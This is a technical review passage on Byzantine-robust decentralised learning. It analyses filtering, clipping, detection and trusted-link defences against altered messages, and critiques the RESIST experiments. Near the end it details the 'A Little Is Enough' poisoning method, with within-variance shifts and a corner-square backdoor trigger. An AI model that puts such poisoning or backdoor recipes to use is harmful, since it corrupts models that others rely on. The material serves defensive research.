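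For fully connected networks, the argument that gave a faster mixing rate also narrows this range. It placed every filtered value between the averages of the M − 2b smallest and M − 2b largest honest values, so we can write each one as a weighted average of honest values in which no weight exceeds 1/(M − 2b). Later rounds average these results, so they cannot raise the largest weight. Since the weights sum to one,

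‖c‖² ≤ 1/(M − 2b)

and the effective number of nodes is at least M − 2b. This uses a different equivalent matrix from the one in Lemma 3.4, but it describes the same updates. With M = 50 and b = 4, at least 42 nodes effectively cooperate, and the scale of the error is at most 0.0045, close to the ideal 0.0041. Because a fully connected network needs M > 4b, the effective number always exceeds half the nodes. The argument does not carry over to sparse networks, where neighbours filter different sets of values.

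### The limit of infinite data

With unlimited data at every node, the statistical error disappears in all the theorems, but other errors may remain.

| Loss | Step size | Quantity bounded | Error left with infinite data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly convex (Theorem 8.2) | Fixed | Disagreement and distance to the lowest-risk model | None, after enough cycles |
| PŁ (Theorem 8.3) | Fixed | Gap between training loss and lowest risk | Proportional to h |
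| Smooth nonconvex (Theorem 8.4) | Shrinking | Smallest squared gradient so far | None, after enough cycles |
| Smooth nonconvex (Theorem 8.5) | 1/√S | Average squared gradient over S cycles | Proportional to 1/√S |

In the strongly convex case, no error is left because the local losses become identical in the limit.

For PŁ losses, Fang and colleagues describe the remaining error as an algorithmic bias that persists even with infinite data, but it seems to come from the proof rather than the algorithm. Their bound on disagreement depends on the distances between the minimisers of different nodes' losses. In a long, nearly flat valley, small sampling differences could leave these minimisers far apart however much data the nodes have. But nodes with identical losses and the same model take the same gradient step, so their gradients do not drive them apart. With a small enough step size, filtering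 would remove any initial disagreement. A bound based on the differences between gradients should therefore shrink to zero as N grows.

Theorem 8.3 also compares the training loss of ŵ with the lowest possible risk, so it does not directly bound ŵ's risk on unseen data. Likewise, Theorems 8.4 and 8.5 bound only the gradient of the training loss. Extending these results to unseen data requires another bound, valid throughout the region, on the difference between the training loss and the risk, or between their gradients. The same grid argument can provide this bound.

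### Nodes that sample different populations

The statistical results assume that all nodes sample from the same population, so they would not apply to hospitals with different patients or sensors in different places. The convergence theorems for fixed datasets still apply in these cases, but with a larger residual error.

If each node draws its data from a different population, each has its own risk, so there is no single risk to minimise. Fang and colleagues list three possible targets: the plain average of the nodes' risks, an average weighted by how much data each node has, and one that uses the mixing weights from training. They leave choosing a target and proving the resulting theorems to future work.

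The choice of target can change the answer. Suppose the outlier example describes five populations, with means of 0, 0, 0, 0 and 10. The plain average of the risks is lowest at 2. If the fifth node holds half of all the data, the average weighted by data is lowest at 5. The mixing weights from trimming give the fifth node no influence, so the target they define is 0. An attack could change those weights. If the plain average is the target, C_0 stays at about 2 however many samples each node collects.

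## Limits on any filter and what extra assumptions buy

In the example of five fully connected nodes, trimming ignored the one node with unusual data and missed the ERM solution by 2. A better filter might reduce that error, but no filter can remove it in every case, because an attacker can make two different learning problems produce the same messages.

### Two worlds with the same messages

Take the five nodes again, with losses ½(w − a_j)², a_1 to a_4 equal to 0, and an attack budget of b = 1. Compare two worlds:

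- In world A, a_5 is 10, so the ERM solution is 2. In every round the attacker intercepts all four messages that node 5 sends. It works out what node 5 would have sent if a_5 were 0, and delivers that instead.
- In world B, a_5 is 0, so the ERM solution is 0. There is no attacker.

Each receiver in world A gets one false message per round, which is within the budget. Nodes 1 to 4 hold the same data and receive the same messages in both worlds, so any method gives them the same final model w in both, or the same distribution of models if the method is randomised. Every number is at least 1 away from either 0 or 2, so the error is at least 1 in one of the worlds.

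Answering 1 would limit the error to 1 in both worlds. But only someone who already knew the two candidates could choose 1, and that answer would be wrong in world B, where nobody is attacking.

In world A, node 5 receives honest messages and might compute the correct answer, 2, but it cannot share this answer with the other nodes because everything it sends passes through the attacker. Cryptographic authentication would let the other nodes reject the forged messages, but it could not deliver node 5's original messages.

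The unavoidable error grows with the range of data that node 5 might hold. If a_5 could be either 0 or c, the two ERM solutions are c/5 apart, so the error is at least c/10 in one of the two worlds. With M nodes, this lower bound is c/(2M), which is unbounded if c is.

Conversely, a method that always finds the ERM solution when there is no attacker gives no protection against one, unless its users know more about the data. If a_5 is really 0 and the attacker makes node 5 look like a node with a_5 = c, the method must answer c/5, and the attacker can choose any c. Sundaram and Gharesifard prove that a single bad node can also steer the other nodes to any value, undetected, if the algorithm always finds the optimum without adversaries.

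Su and Vaidya (2015), in *Byzantine Multi-Agent Optimization*, studied problems with one parameter, convex losses and up to f bad nodes. They showed that the honest nodes can minimise some weighted sum of their losses, but that with h honest nodes, no algorithm can guarantee a positive weight for more than h − f of those losses. Trimming gives a similar result in world A, where only four of the five losses count.

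### Agreement is an easier goal

Most research on consensus with faulty links has a weaker goal than ERM. Tseng and Vaidya require only that the nodes' values converge within the range of the starting values. If the nodes start at their own a_j, 0 is an acceptable outcome in both worlds, so the two-world argument does not apply. A network can therefore meet Tseng and Vaidya's conditions for agreement and still be unable to find the plain average.

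Whether processes can agree exactly on one choice depends heavily on whether faults can concentrate on one sender, as they can in Santoro and Widmayer's impossibility result. Schmid, Weiss and Keidar show that n processes can reach consensus despite a number of moving faults proportional to n² in every round, if the numbers of faulty links into and out of each process are both capped.

A cap on outgoing links would also break the two-world argument. Suppose the attacker can alter at most one incoming and one outgoing link per node in each round. The five nodes could then share their data by a simple vote:

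1. Node 5 sends a_5 to everyone. At most one of the other nodes receives a false value.
2. Node 5 sends a_5 again, and the other nodes forward the value they received.
3. Node 1 now has five reports of a_5, one from the first round and four from the second. At most two are false, so the majority is right.

If all the nodes do this at once, every node learns all five means and can compute the exact ERM solution. With a cap of b in each direction, a node has M reports of each value and at most 2b are false, so the vote works if M > 4b. Trimming needs the same condition on a complete network.

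The vote needs little communication here only because one number describes each node's loss. For general losses, the nodes would have to forward one another's gradients at every step, so each message would carry M vectors instead of one. The link attack that Fang and colleagues study also has no cap on outgoing links, so exact solutions require some other assumption.

### Losses that share a minimiser

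World A is a problem only because node 5's data change the answer. Zhai, Liu and colleagues (2023) assume in *Byzantine-Resilient Multi-Agent Distributed Exact Optimization with Less Data* that no small group of nodes can change the answer. With up to f bad nodes among n, the losses are 2f-redundant if the combined loss of any n − 2f honest nodes has the same minimisers as the combined loss of all the honest nodes. For the toy losses with n = 5 and f = 1, this requires all the a_j to be equal.

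Zhai and colleagues cite an earlier proof that the condition is necessary and sufficient for an exact solution. The condition can hold when many sensors observe the same quantity, or when all the nodes learn from one population.

Redundancy makes an exact solution possible, but not every filter will find it. In the earlier two-parameter example, all ten losses had their minimum at the origin, which is as redundant as losses can be, and the attacker still drove trimmed averaging arbitrarily far away. Zhai and colleagues add a second filter. Their nodes send gradients as well as models. Each node trims the models one parameter at a time, discards the f longest gradients it receives, and steps along the sum of the others and its own. It then projects the result back into a fixed box. With suitably shrinking steps, the honest nodes converge to the exact minimiser if the average loss is strongly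 convex, the gradients are Lipschitz continuous, and every honest node has more than

3f + 1 + (1 − λ/(√d μ)) n

incoming neighbours. Here λ is the strong-convexity constant of the average loss and μ is the smoothness constant of the individual losses.

This requirement is hard to meet for models with many parameters. No node can have more than n − 1 neighbours, so even in the best case, λ = μ, the network needs more than (3f + 2)√d nodes. For f = 1 and a linear classifier with 7,840 parameters, that is at least 443 nodes, almost all linked to one another. The condition also excludes the version of the diverging example with two bad nodes among twelve, because each node would need more than 18 neighbours. Zhai and colleagues report numerical experiments that agree with their theorem.

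The proof does not cover links that change. Its bound on the filtered gradients depends only on how many false messages one receiver gets, so that step would still hold. But the theorem assumes at most f bad nodes in the whole network, and a link attacker with b = 1 can alter a message from every node.

### Finding the attackers by their statistics

With a stronger assumption about the data, nodes can identify attackers instead of only limiting their influence. *Toward Exact Convergence in Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Learning* (Zhang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) assumes that all honest nodes sample from one population and that every attacker samples from a different one, so an outlier is by definition an attacker.

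Their method first runs any existing robust algorithm until the honest models nearly agree. Each node then splits some data that it has held back into two halves, computes a gradient on each half, and sends both gradients to its neighbours. A receiver estimates the typical gradient ĝ robustly from the first halves. In its simplest form, the score of neighbour j is the inner product

S_j = (g_j⁽¹⁾ − ĝ)ᵀ(g_j⁽²⁾ − ĝ)

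An honest neighbour's two deviations come from independent samples, so the score is about as likely to be negative as positive. A bad neighbour's two gradients deviate in the same direction, which makes the score large and positive.

The node then uses the negative scores to set the threshold. Suppose it has eleven neighbours, with scores of −3, −1.5, −1, 0.5, 1, 2, 8, 9, 10, 11 and 12. Six scores lie above a threshold just over 1.5, and one lies below the matching negative threshold. Since honest scores are roughly symmetric, about one of the six is probably honest, which gives an estimated false-alarm rate of 1/6. If the allowed rate is 0.2, the node cuts off all six neighbours. If the five highest scores belong to attackers, the node loses one honest neighbour, the one with a score of 2.

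After the cuts, the mixing matrix is fixed but only row-stochastic. Because the matrix is fixed, each node can estimate its own long-run influence and divide its gradient steps by it, which removes the bias that unequal weights would cause. Zhang and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the average squared gradient over K steps falls in proportion to 1/√(mK), where m is the number of honest nodes. There is no residual error, and the rate has the same order as it would without an attacker. The proof requires the bad nodes' gradients to differ enough from the honest ones to stand out from the noise.

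They tested the method on MNIST, a standard set of images of handwritten digits, with 150 nodes, a fifth of them bad. It found every bad neighbour, but honest neighbours made up between 3.6% and 39.9% of those it cut off, against a target of 20%. When the bad nodes sent reversed gradients, a robust method called IOS reached 10.9% accuracy on its own and 97.4% when used only for the warm-up. Another method, BALANCE, went from 97.2% to 97.3%. The benefit depends heavily on how well the warm-up method copes with the attack on its own.

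The method runs detection once and then uses plain averaging with no filter, so its guarantee fails if an attacker switches to new links after the detection phase. The method would also cut off an honest hospital with unusual patients.

### Trusted links with protected feedback

Of the methods here, only the one from Liu and colleagues' work on Byzantine edge attacks has a proof designed for moving link attacks. They assume that each node knows certain incoming links are trustworthy. The trusted links may change over time, but those within every window of a fixed length must together connect every node to every other. A separate protected channel carries single numbers from the receiver of each trusted link back to its sender. The attacker can alter any number of the other links.

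A node checks values from untrusted links against its trusted values, which include its own. Suppose it holds 0 and receives 4 over a trusted link and 3 over an untrusted one. It accepts the 3 because 3 lies between the trusted values, and rewrites it as ¾ × 4 + ¼ × 0. It would ignore a 9, which is outside that range. With more than one parameter, the node first checks each parameter's range and then moves an accepted message to the nearest weighted average of the trusted models.

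An accepted message can therefore only change how much weight each trusted model gets. In the example the trusted neighbour's weight rises from 1 to 1.75 and the node's own from 1 to 1.25. This is the same kind of influence that the attacker has over RESIST, but here the nodes can correct for it:

1. The receiver reports the weight of 1.75 to the sender over the protected channel.
2. The sender adds up the weights that all its receivers report, itself included, and divides by the total so that its outgoing weights sum to one.
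3. The nodes use these weights to update a number z_i at each node, which equals the weight of node i's model in the network's long-run average.
4. Node i divides its gradient step by its current z_i. Nodes with more influence take smaller steps, so every loss counts equally.

In world A, a trusted link out of node 5 would give its data their full weight.

Liu and colleagues prove their results for losses that change over time, when a node can measure the loss at chosen points but not its gradient. One version of the algorithm estimates the gradient from two measurements in a random direction, and another uses two measurements per parameter. They measure dynamic regret, the sum over T rounds of the gap between the network's loss at a node's model and the lowest possible loss in that round. If the losses are convex and the best model moves less and less from round to round, the regret grows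 more slowly than T, so the average excess loss tends to zero. If the losses are fixed and strongly convex, the squared distance to the exact ERM solution falls in proportion to 1/t.

The trusted links alone are enough to reach the solution, so the untrusted messages only add speed. To measure this speedup, Liu and colleagues simulated ten nodes in two groups, with a trusted link between the groups in one round out of 20. The second version took about 2,680 rounds to bring the average regret down to 1 and keep it there, compared with 6,480 when it used only trusted links. When the trusted link appeared ever more rarely, which breaks the theorem's assumptions, it took about 23,000 rounds with the untrusted messages and 170,000 without them. The gain was modest in their random networks. The false messages in these simulations were random noise, so the tests show little about an attacker who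 chooses plausible values to distort the weights.

### Clipping instead of discarding

Without trusted links, a node can still limit how far any one message moves it. He, Karimireddy and Jaggi (2022), in *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Learning via ClippedGossip*, use the update

x_i(t+1) = Σ_j W_ij (x_i(t) + clip(x_j(t) − x_i(t), τ_i))

where clip shortens a difference to length τ_i if it is longer and leaves its direction unchanged. In the earlier trimming example, a node held 2 and received 1, 3, 4 and a false 100. With equal weights and τ = 2, the differences −1, 1, 2 and 98 become −1, 1, 2 and 2, so the node moves to 2.8, close to the 3 that trimming gave.

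Clipping acts on the whole model rather than on each parameter. A clipped honest message lies on the line between the sender's model and the receiver's, so clipping does not mix parameters from different neighbours as coordinate-wise trimming does. An honest outlier also keeps some influence, because clipping moves its message closer to the receiver's model but never discards it.

The guarantee of He and colleagues depends on two numbers. The spectral gap γ is close to 1 when the honest nodes are well connected and close to 0 when they are not. The largest total weight that any honest node gives to bad neighbours is δ. One round multiplies the honest models' root-mean-square distance from their old average by at most

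1 − γ + c√δ

for some constant c, if the clipping radius is right. For smooth nonconvex losses, training then reaches a region where the squared gradient is of order δ/γ² times the variance between the honest nodes' gradients. In simulations of consensus, the error of ClippedGossip rose almost linearly with δ/γ², while the trimmed mean and the median left large errors even when δ was small and γ large.

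The radius is hard to choose in practice. Gaucher, Dieuleveut and Hendrikx (2024) point out in *Unified Breakdown Analysis for Byzantine Robust Gossip* that the theorem's radius depends on which neighbours are honest, which nobody knows. He et al. used a practical rule in their experiments, but their theory does not cover it.

They also show that a poor connection between groups can matter more than the number of attackers. Two groups, A and B, are each fully connected internally but joined by only one link, and a single bad node has one link to each group. Every node in A holds 0. In one case, B also holds 0 and the bad node pretends to be a group that holds 1. In the other, B holds 1 and the bad node pretends to be a group that holds 0. In both cases, A sees one neighbouring group at 0 and one at 1, but the true average is 0 in the first case and ½ in the second. Any answer is therefore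 wrong by at least ¼ in one of them.

If one link joins the two groups, a link attacker can hide half of the network's data from A without the extra node, by falsifying the message that crosses that link from B to A.

### How much weight attackers can have

Gaucher and colleagues look for the point at which every method breaks down on sparse networks. They measure the honest network by its algebraic connectivity μ, the second-smallest eigenvalue of the Laplacian matrix that describes its links. μ is zero if the network is in separate pieces, and equals the number of nodes if all nodes are linked to each other with weight 1. Let k be the largest total weight of bad neighbours at any honest node. A method counts as robust if applying it once always brings the honest nodes closer, on average, to the mean of their starting values.

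No method can be robust on every network with a given μ and k if μ ≤ 2k. *Achieving Optimal Breakdown for Byzantine Robust Gossip* (Gaucher, Dieuleveut and Hendrikx, 2024), an earlier version of the paper, sketches the network behind this result. It has three fully connected groups of equal size, and each node also has links to k nodes in each of the other two groups. Two groups are honest and the third is bad. The honest part has an algebraic connectivity of exactly 2k, and neither honest group can tell which of the other two is bad. This is the two-world argument again, with whole groups in place of single nodes.

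On a fully connected network, the limit means fewer than a third of the nodes can be bad, which matches the classical results. For other networks, it limits what one can prove from μ and k alone, since a particular network with μ ≤ 2k may still tolerate the attack.

Gaucher and colleagues also propose a clipping rule that a node can compute. If all links have weight 1, the node sorts the distances to its neighbours' models and clips at the 2k-th largest. In the example above, with k = 1, the distances are 98, 2, 1 and 1, so the clipping radius is 2. The method is robust if μ > 4k, which on a fully connected network means fewer than one bad node in five. With 100 nodes, it tolerates 19 bad nodes, compared with the theoretical maximum of 33. Whether a practical rule can close this gap is an open question.

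To test sparse networks, they designed an attack called Spectral Heterogeneity. An older attack, Dissensus, pushes each node away from its neighbours, which increases disagreement in the next round, but later rounds of averaging can undo much of this. The new attack uses the Fiedler vector, which is the eigenvector for μ. The signs of its entries split the network where its connections are weakest, and differences between the two sides fade slowest. The bad nodes therefore push the two sides in opposite directions. On MNIST, with μ = 16, this did more damage than Dissensus to ClippedGossip, IOS and a rule that discards the furthest models, while the new clipping rule held up well.

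A link attacker could make the same pushes, since the attack needs only one suitable false message at each node. The robustness result also carries over to altered links that change between rounds, but with a condition on outgoing links. In each round, the proof removes every altered link in both directions and adds an imaginary bad neighbour at each of its ends. All M nodes are then honest, and the one-round bound applies to the remaining links. The altered links can differ in the next round because the bound uses only the current models.

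If each node of a fully connected network has at most c altered links per round, counting both directions, the remaining network has μ ≥ M − 2c, so the clipping rule is robust when M > 6c. If the attacker alters everything that node 5 sends, the remaining network has μ = 0 and the guarantee disappears, as it must by the two-world argument. He and colleagues' bound for one round carries over in the same way, although their threat model explicitly excludes tampering between honest nodes. The training theorems in both papers build on such rounds but cover only a fixed set of bad nodes.

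### Dropping suspicious links at random

The method in *Convergence of Byzantine-Resilient Gradient Tracking via Probabilistic Edge Dropout* combines clipping with random cuts. Two neighbours compare their models and their estimates of the average gradient. Each comparison gives a score between 0 and 4, the squared distance relative to the size of the vectors. If the total score S is at most a tolerance S_0, the link stays. Otherwise it survives the round with probability

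e^(−λ(S − S_0))

where λ sets how harshly the rule treats suspicion. Both ends share the same random draw, so they drop the link together and each moves its weight to its own value. The mixing matrix therefore stays doubly stochastic.

If every link to a bad node is always cut, the honest nodes converge geometrically to the minimiser of their average loss, up to an error caused only by using random batches of data. Differences between the honest nodes' losses add no bias. But assuming complete isolation amounts to assuming that the nodes already know who the attackers are, and the scoring rule can never achieve it. The total score cannot exceed 8, so with λ = 1 and S_0 = 1, even the most suspicious link is kept about once in 1,100 rounds. A bad node that imitates an honest one with different data could keep its score low and stay connected throughout.

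Clipping limits each false message, but when bad links sometimes survive, the errors in the gradient estimates still add up from round to round. A second version of the method discards a fraction β of each estimate's value in every round. The accumulated error then levels off at a size that depends on the largest change a clipped message can cause, multiplied by (1 − β)/β, a factor of 9 when β = 0.1. On MNIST, this version beat the coordinate-wise trimmed mean by up to 4.3 percentage points under attacks designed to be inconspicuous.

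The proof does not cover links where an attacker alters messages in only one direction. The receiver of the false message would compute a high score while the node at the other end computed a low one, so the two could disagree about whether to drop the link. If they did, the matrix would no longer be doubly stochastic.

### Permission to raise an alarm

The methods so far must always produce a model. *VALID*, by Bakshi, Ghasvarianjahromi and colleagues, relaxes this requirement. The nodes must find the exact ERM solution when there is no attacker. If there is one, each honest node must either end up with an acceptable model or declare that an attacker is present. Once a node declares an attacker, the nodes can switch to a more cautious method or try to identify the attacker.

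VALID first trains with ordinary, unfiltered decentralised gradient descent, and then checks the record of the run. Each node uses short hashes of the messages to verify that its neighbours sent the same thing to everyone and that their updates follow from what they received. The nodes then share estimates of their final gradients. These must sum to roughly zero, as they would at the ERM solution, and their average squared length must not exceed a known heterogeneity limit H. Any node that finds a violation raises an alarm, which its neighbours pass on.

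For smooth, strongly convex losses, Bakshi and colleagues prove that the error falls as 1/T over T rounds, the same rate as without any checks. A model is acceptable if it would be exactly right for some data that the bad nodes might have held within the limit H. They note that no protocol can exclude such models, since a bad node may act like an honest node with those data.

In the five-node example, H must be at least 16 to allow for an honest node with a_5 = 10, because the gradients at the solution are 2, 2, 2, 2 and −8. If node 5 is bad and the other four hold data with mean 0, a model w passes the checks when 4w² ≤ 16, so node 5 can move the others anywhere between −2 and 2 without causing an alarm. A smaller H would narrow this range but would cause false alarms when an honest node had unusual data.

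Bakshi and colleagues tested VALID on MNIST with 20 nodes in two groups joined by two links. When the groups had different data and there was no attacker, VALID learned faster than two filtering methods, one of which was BRIDGE with the median. When one node added random noise to its messages, VALID's accuracy fell as the noise grew, while the filtering methods were hardly affected. VALID's checks did detect the attack, and a tuning parameter determined how weak an attack they could detect.

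VALID's guarantee assumes reliable links and a fixed set of bad nodes, so it does not cover attacks that move between links. If the attacker controls everything that node 5 sends, including its part in the checks, node 5 looks to the other four nodes like a consistent neighbour with different data, and they accept the result. Node 5 can detect this by comparing what it sent with what the others report receiving, but it has to send its alarm over the same links. If even one of its outgoing links is free of the attacker, the alarm could spread through the network. However, the attacker can also forge an alarm, and a single forged alarm is enough to make the nodes abandon a run that was going well.

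## What the simulations tested and found

The convergence proofs need values of J that no computer could run, so only experiments can show that RESIST works at practical settings. Fang and colleagues trained models on two standard labelled image datasets and found that RESIST loses little accuracy under attack. However, they altered only a handful of links in each network, far fewer than their attack model permits.

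### The main comparison

Fang and colleagues link each pair of nodes with a fixed probability, usually 0.5. Most of their networks have 50 nodes. On MNIST, they divide the 60,000 training images of handwritten digits equally among the nodes and train a linear classifier, with a penalty that makes its loss strongly convex. On CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images of objects in ten classes, they train a convolutional neural network with four convolutional layers and two fully connected layers. Accuracy is the share of 10,000 test images that a model classifies correctly, averaged over all the nodes' models.

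In the basic attack, the attacker picks some links at random and replaces every message on them with random numbers between −1 and 0. The baseline is DGD with several rounds of unfiltered averaging before each gradient step. Each extra unfiltered round brings in more false data, as the displacement formula showed, so this baseline is more vulnerable than ordinary DGD.

| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
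| J | 11 | 6 |
| DGD, no attack | 88.16% | 59.24% |
| DGD, one altered link | Accuracy drops sharply | Training fails to converge |
| RESIST, accuracy lost to the attack at b = 4 | About 0.7 points | About 0.6 points |

The last row shows RESIST's losses under attack relative to its performance without an attack. On CIFAR-10 with b = 1, the loss is about 0.3 points.

These averages could hide a serious failure at one node. With 50 nodes, an average loss of 0.7 points could mean that every node loses 0.7 points, or that one node loses 35 and the others lose nothing.

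On MNIST, accuracy falls by about 1.1 points between b = 2 and b = 8. The attacker alters more links at b = 8, but the filter also discards more honest messages and the probability of a link between two nodes rises from 0.5 to 0.75, so the drop doesn't measure the effect of the attack alone.

### Filtering rounds and network size

Fang and colleagues test the effect of J with 50 nodes and b = 1. They also compare the J = 2 run with BRIDGE-T and REDGRAF's trimmed-mean method.

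The MNIST simulations used J = 2, 6, 11, 21 and 51. A larger J can reduce the training loss faster per communication round, even with far fewer gradient steps. After about 4,000 rounds, the loss falls along a nearly straight line on a logarithmic scale, as expected with geometric convergence.

Fang and colleagues test J = 2, 3, 6 and 9 on CIFAR-10, and accuracy rises as J increases to 6. With J = 9 the model learns more slowly but still ends with higher accuracy than with J = 2. They count communication rounds rather than seconds, so these runs do not measure how much time a larger J would save.

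The simulations also vary the network size from 10 to 100 nodes, with b equal to a tenth of the number of nodes. On MNIST with J = 11, results are stable up to 50 nodes, but with 100 nodes training starts to oscillate after about 7,000 rounds. Raising J to 21 makes it stable again. On CIFAR-10, a larger J also helps with 100 nodes, while J = 3 and J = 6 do about equally well with 20 nodes.

Fang and colleagues consider this consistent with their theorem, which requires a larger J in larger networks. But the theorem's threshold is far above both 11 and 21, so it cannot explain why one works and the other doesn't, and for now the finding is a practical rule of thumb.

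The attacker also alters a smaller share of the links as the network grows. With ten nodes, it alters one of about 22 links (4.4%), and with a hundred nodes, ten of about 2,475 (0.4%). These runs therefore show that RESIST can train larger networks, but not that it withstands the same intensity of attack in them.

### Other filters and other attacks

The RESIST loop can use filters other than the trimmed mean. Fang and colleagues try three:

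- The coordinate-wise median takes the middle value of each parameter.
- Krum picks the one model that is closest to its nearest neighbours among the others, and discards the rest.
- Bulyan uses Krum repeatedly to select a set of models, then applies a form of trimmed mean to that set.

On MNIST, with b = 2 and b = 4, all four filters give similar accuracy. On CIFAR-10, the median does about as well as the trimmed mean, but Krum does noticeably worse. One likely reason is that Krum copies a single model and so loses the benefit of averaging. The CIFAR-10 tests omit Bulyan because it needs too much computation for a model with so many parameters.

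The choice of attack matters more than the number of altered links. On CIFAR-10, Fang and colleagues compare random numbers with three other kinds of false message:

- the true message with every sign reversed;
- a message made of zeros;
- the model that the sender would have produced if someone had shuffled its training labels.

Final accuracy differs by up to about 6 points between attack types, while raising b from 2 to 4 lowers it by less than 1 point for any type. Reversed signs and zeros tend to lower accuracy more than random numbers do. The 0.6-point loss in the main comparison therefore comes from one of the milder attacks.

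Zeros may do more damage because many weights in a neural network are close to zero, so a false zero often lies among the honest values and survives trimming. However, none of the four attacks was designed with the filter in mind.

### Uneven data and DRSA

Fang and colleagues test RESIST on uneven data by giving each group of five nodes the images of only one MNIST digit. They compare RESIST with DRSA, which limits the influence of each message without discarding any.

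Peng, Li and Ling (2020), in *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Stochastic Optimization over Static and Time-Varying Networks*, designed DRSA to resist attacks on nodes. At each step, a node moves each parameter down its local gradient and a fixed distance towards each neighbour's value, however far away that value is. If a node holds 2 and receives 1, 3, 4 and a false 100, one of these values moves the parameter down and three move it up. Their net effect is to raise it by twice the fixed distance, and would be the same if the false value were a million.

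The size of each pull depends on a penalty λ. If λ is large enough and nobody attacks, solving the penalised problem gives the exact joint solution. But a larger λ gives attackers more influence. The error that Peng and colleagues cannot rule out grows with λ² and with the square of the number of bad neighbours at each honest node.

When each node holds one digit, both methods do well without an attack. Both lose about 1% with two altered links and about 3% with four. The losses are smaller when each node holds two digits.

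This result is better than the earlier outlier example might suggest, since each digit's nodes are a minority whose models the filter could ignore. One possible explanation is that every digit is equally rare, so trimming may weaken the scores for all ten digits by similar amounts and leave the correct digit with the highest score. A network in which only one group has unusual data would be a harder test.

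Fang and colleagues contrast their result with a drop of about 8% that the earlier BRIDGE paper reports for attacks on nodes with similarly uneven data. They attribute the difference to link attacks leaving every dataset intact. The number of false messages may also matter, because a bad node can falsify everything it sends, which is about 25 messages per round in a network like theirs.

Peng and colleagues have already tested a different attack on uneven data, in a network of 30 nodes where three nodes hold the data for each digit. The six nodes with the digits 8 and 9 are malicious, and they all send copies of one honest node's model. The honest nodes cannot learn 8 or 9, so the best possible accuracy is about 80%. Plain averaging does well, and DRSA almost matches it. Versions of the trimmed-mean methods ByRDiE and BRIDGE do poorly because the copies make nine nodes appear to agree on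 one digit, and the filter favours those nine over the rest.

Fang and colleagues use only random numbers in their tests with uneven data, though a link attacker could also send copies, as in the earlier isolation example.

### Four altered links instead of two hundred

In the theory, b is the largest number of altered incoming links at any one node. Fang and colleagues describe the experiments in ways that only make sense if b counts the altered links in the whole network. They say that they select exactly b links at random, that b is the actual number of compromised links per communication round, and that scaling b with the number of nodes keeps the ratio of compromised links to nodes comparable.

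With 50 nodes and a link probability of 0.5, the network has about 612 two-way links, which carry about 1,225 messages per round. At b = 4, the theory allows the attacker to alter four messages at each node, or 200 in total. In the experiments, the attacker alters four links, which means four false messages per round, or eight if it changes both directions.

The filter is therefore set for a heavier attack than the one simulated. Every node discards eight values, but if each altered link carries one false message, there is an 88% chance that no node receives more than one false message. At least 42 of the 50 nodes never receive a false message directly.

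In most runs, the attacker alters the same links throughout, so these runs do not test an attacker who moves between links.

A further problem with the b = 16 run is that its network does not meet the connectivity condition. To meet it, Fang and colleagues link all 50 nodes to one another, but a fully connected network satisfies the condition only if M > 4b, which here requires at least 65 nodes. With 50 nodes, b can be at most 12.

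An attacker could exploit this without using its whole budget. Suppose 25 nodes hold 0 and 25 hold 1. Each node at 0 receives 24 zeros and 25 ones. If the attacker changes nine of those ones to zeros, 16 ones remain, and the filter removes them all because it drops the 16 highest values. The same attack on the other group keeps it at 1, so the groups never agree. This attack takes 450 false messages per round, while the experiment alters 16 links at random. The run shows that RESIST can cope with a few random faults even when the conditions of its theorems don't hold, but not that it tolerates 16 altered links at each node.

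The CIFAR-10 tests also fall outside the theorems in other ways. The nodes update their models with Adam, which rescales each parameter's step using past gradients, whereas the theorems assume plain gradient steps. The theorems also assume that the loss is smooth everywhere, but the network's loss is only piecewise smooth. Fang and colleagues also try step sizes that shrink in proportion to 1/t, and get about the same final accuracy as with a well-tuned constant step. The theorem for shrinking steps covers only schedules that shrink more slowly than 1/t.

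### Attacks within honest variation

*A Little Is Enough* (Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg, 2019) showed that an attacker can do serious damage with values that look normal. It studied training with a central server, where existing defences assumed that harmful values would be far from honest ones. Honest workers' updates also differ from one another, because each worker uses different data, and an attacker can choose harmful values that stay within this variation. The attacker in the paper controls some of the workers, or only the messages between workers and the server.

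The attack has three steps:

1. The attacker estimates the mean and standard deviation of each parameter from the workers it controls. It does not need to see anyone else's data.
2. It chooses a number z small enough that some honest workers probably lie further from the mean than z standard deviations.
3. All the bad workers send the mean plus z standard deviations, for every parameter.

Baruch and colleagues set z to the largest shift that still lets the attacker control the median. With 24 bad workers out of 50, the attacker needs two honest workers whose values are further from the mean than its own to form a majority of 26. In a normal distribution, about 4% of values lie more than 1.75 standard deviations above the mean, and 4% of 50 is two, so z can be about 1.75. With 12 bad workers out of 51, the same rule gives only about 0.6. Their experiments used shifts larger than 0.6, 1.5 on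 MNIST and 1 on CIFAR-10, and still did damage.

The table shows their results on CIFAR-10, where the model reached 59.6% accuracy without an attack. The second column gives the share of that accuracy lost when a fifth of the workers shift every parameter by one standard deviation. The third column comes from a separate test of a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a chosen signal triggers. The attacker trained the model to give a particular label to any image with a bright square in one corner, and changed each parameter by at most 0.2 standard deviations.

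| Server's rule | Accuracy lost to the shift | Images with the square that got the attacker's label |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 28% | 7.3% |
| Trimmed mean | 45% | 80.7% |
| Bulyan | 52% | 84.3% |
| Krum | 66% | 95.1% |

The plain average did best in both tests because it diluted the false values with all the honest ones, while the filters discarded some of the honest values. A single enormous value would still defeat the plain average. Krum did worst because it often chose the attacker's model. The trimmed mean in these tests keeps the values nearest the median. This differs slightly from the version in RESIST, but Baruch and colleagues report similar results for both.

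The backdoor would be hard to notice from accuracy alone. On MNIST with the trimmed mean, accuracy on ordinary images fell only from 96.1% to 95.3%, yet the model gave every image with the square the attacker's label. Fang and colleagues measure only loss and accuracy on ordinary images, so their tests would not reveal such an attack on RESIST.

The conference version, *A little is enough* (2019), adds a harder set of images, CIFAR-100. It reports that fewer than a quarter of the workers can reduce accuracy by 50% on all three sets.

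### How large a shift the full budget allows

A rough calculation shows that small, consistent shifts could matter for RESIST too. On the 50-node networks, a typical node has about 24 neighbours. Suppose b = 4 and the attacker replaces four messages at every node with very large positive numbers. The filter drops those four and the four lowest of the 20 honest messages, then averages the remaining 16 with the node's own value.

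The false values are gone, but the average is too high because the only honest values the filter has discarded are low ones. If the honest values follow a normal distribution, the error is about 0.3 standard deviations. It occurs at every node and for every parameter, and later filtering rounds in the same cycle increase it slightly. The attacker can also choose the direction of the error separately for each parameter.

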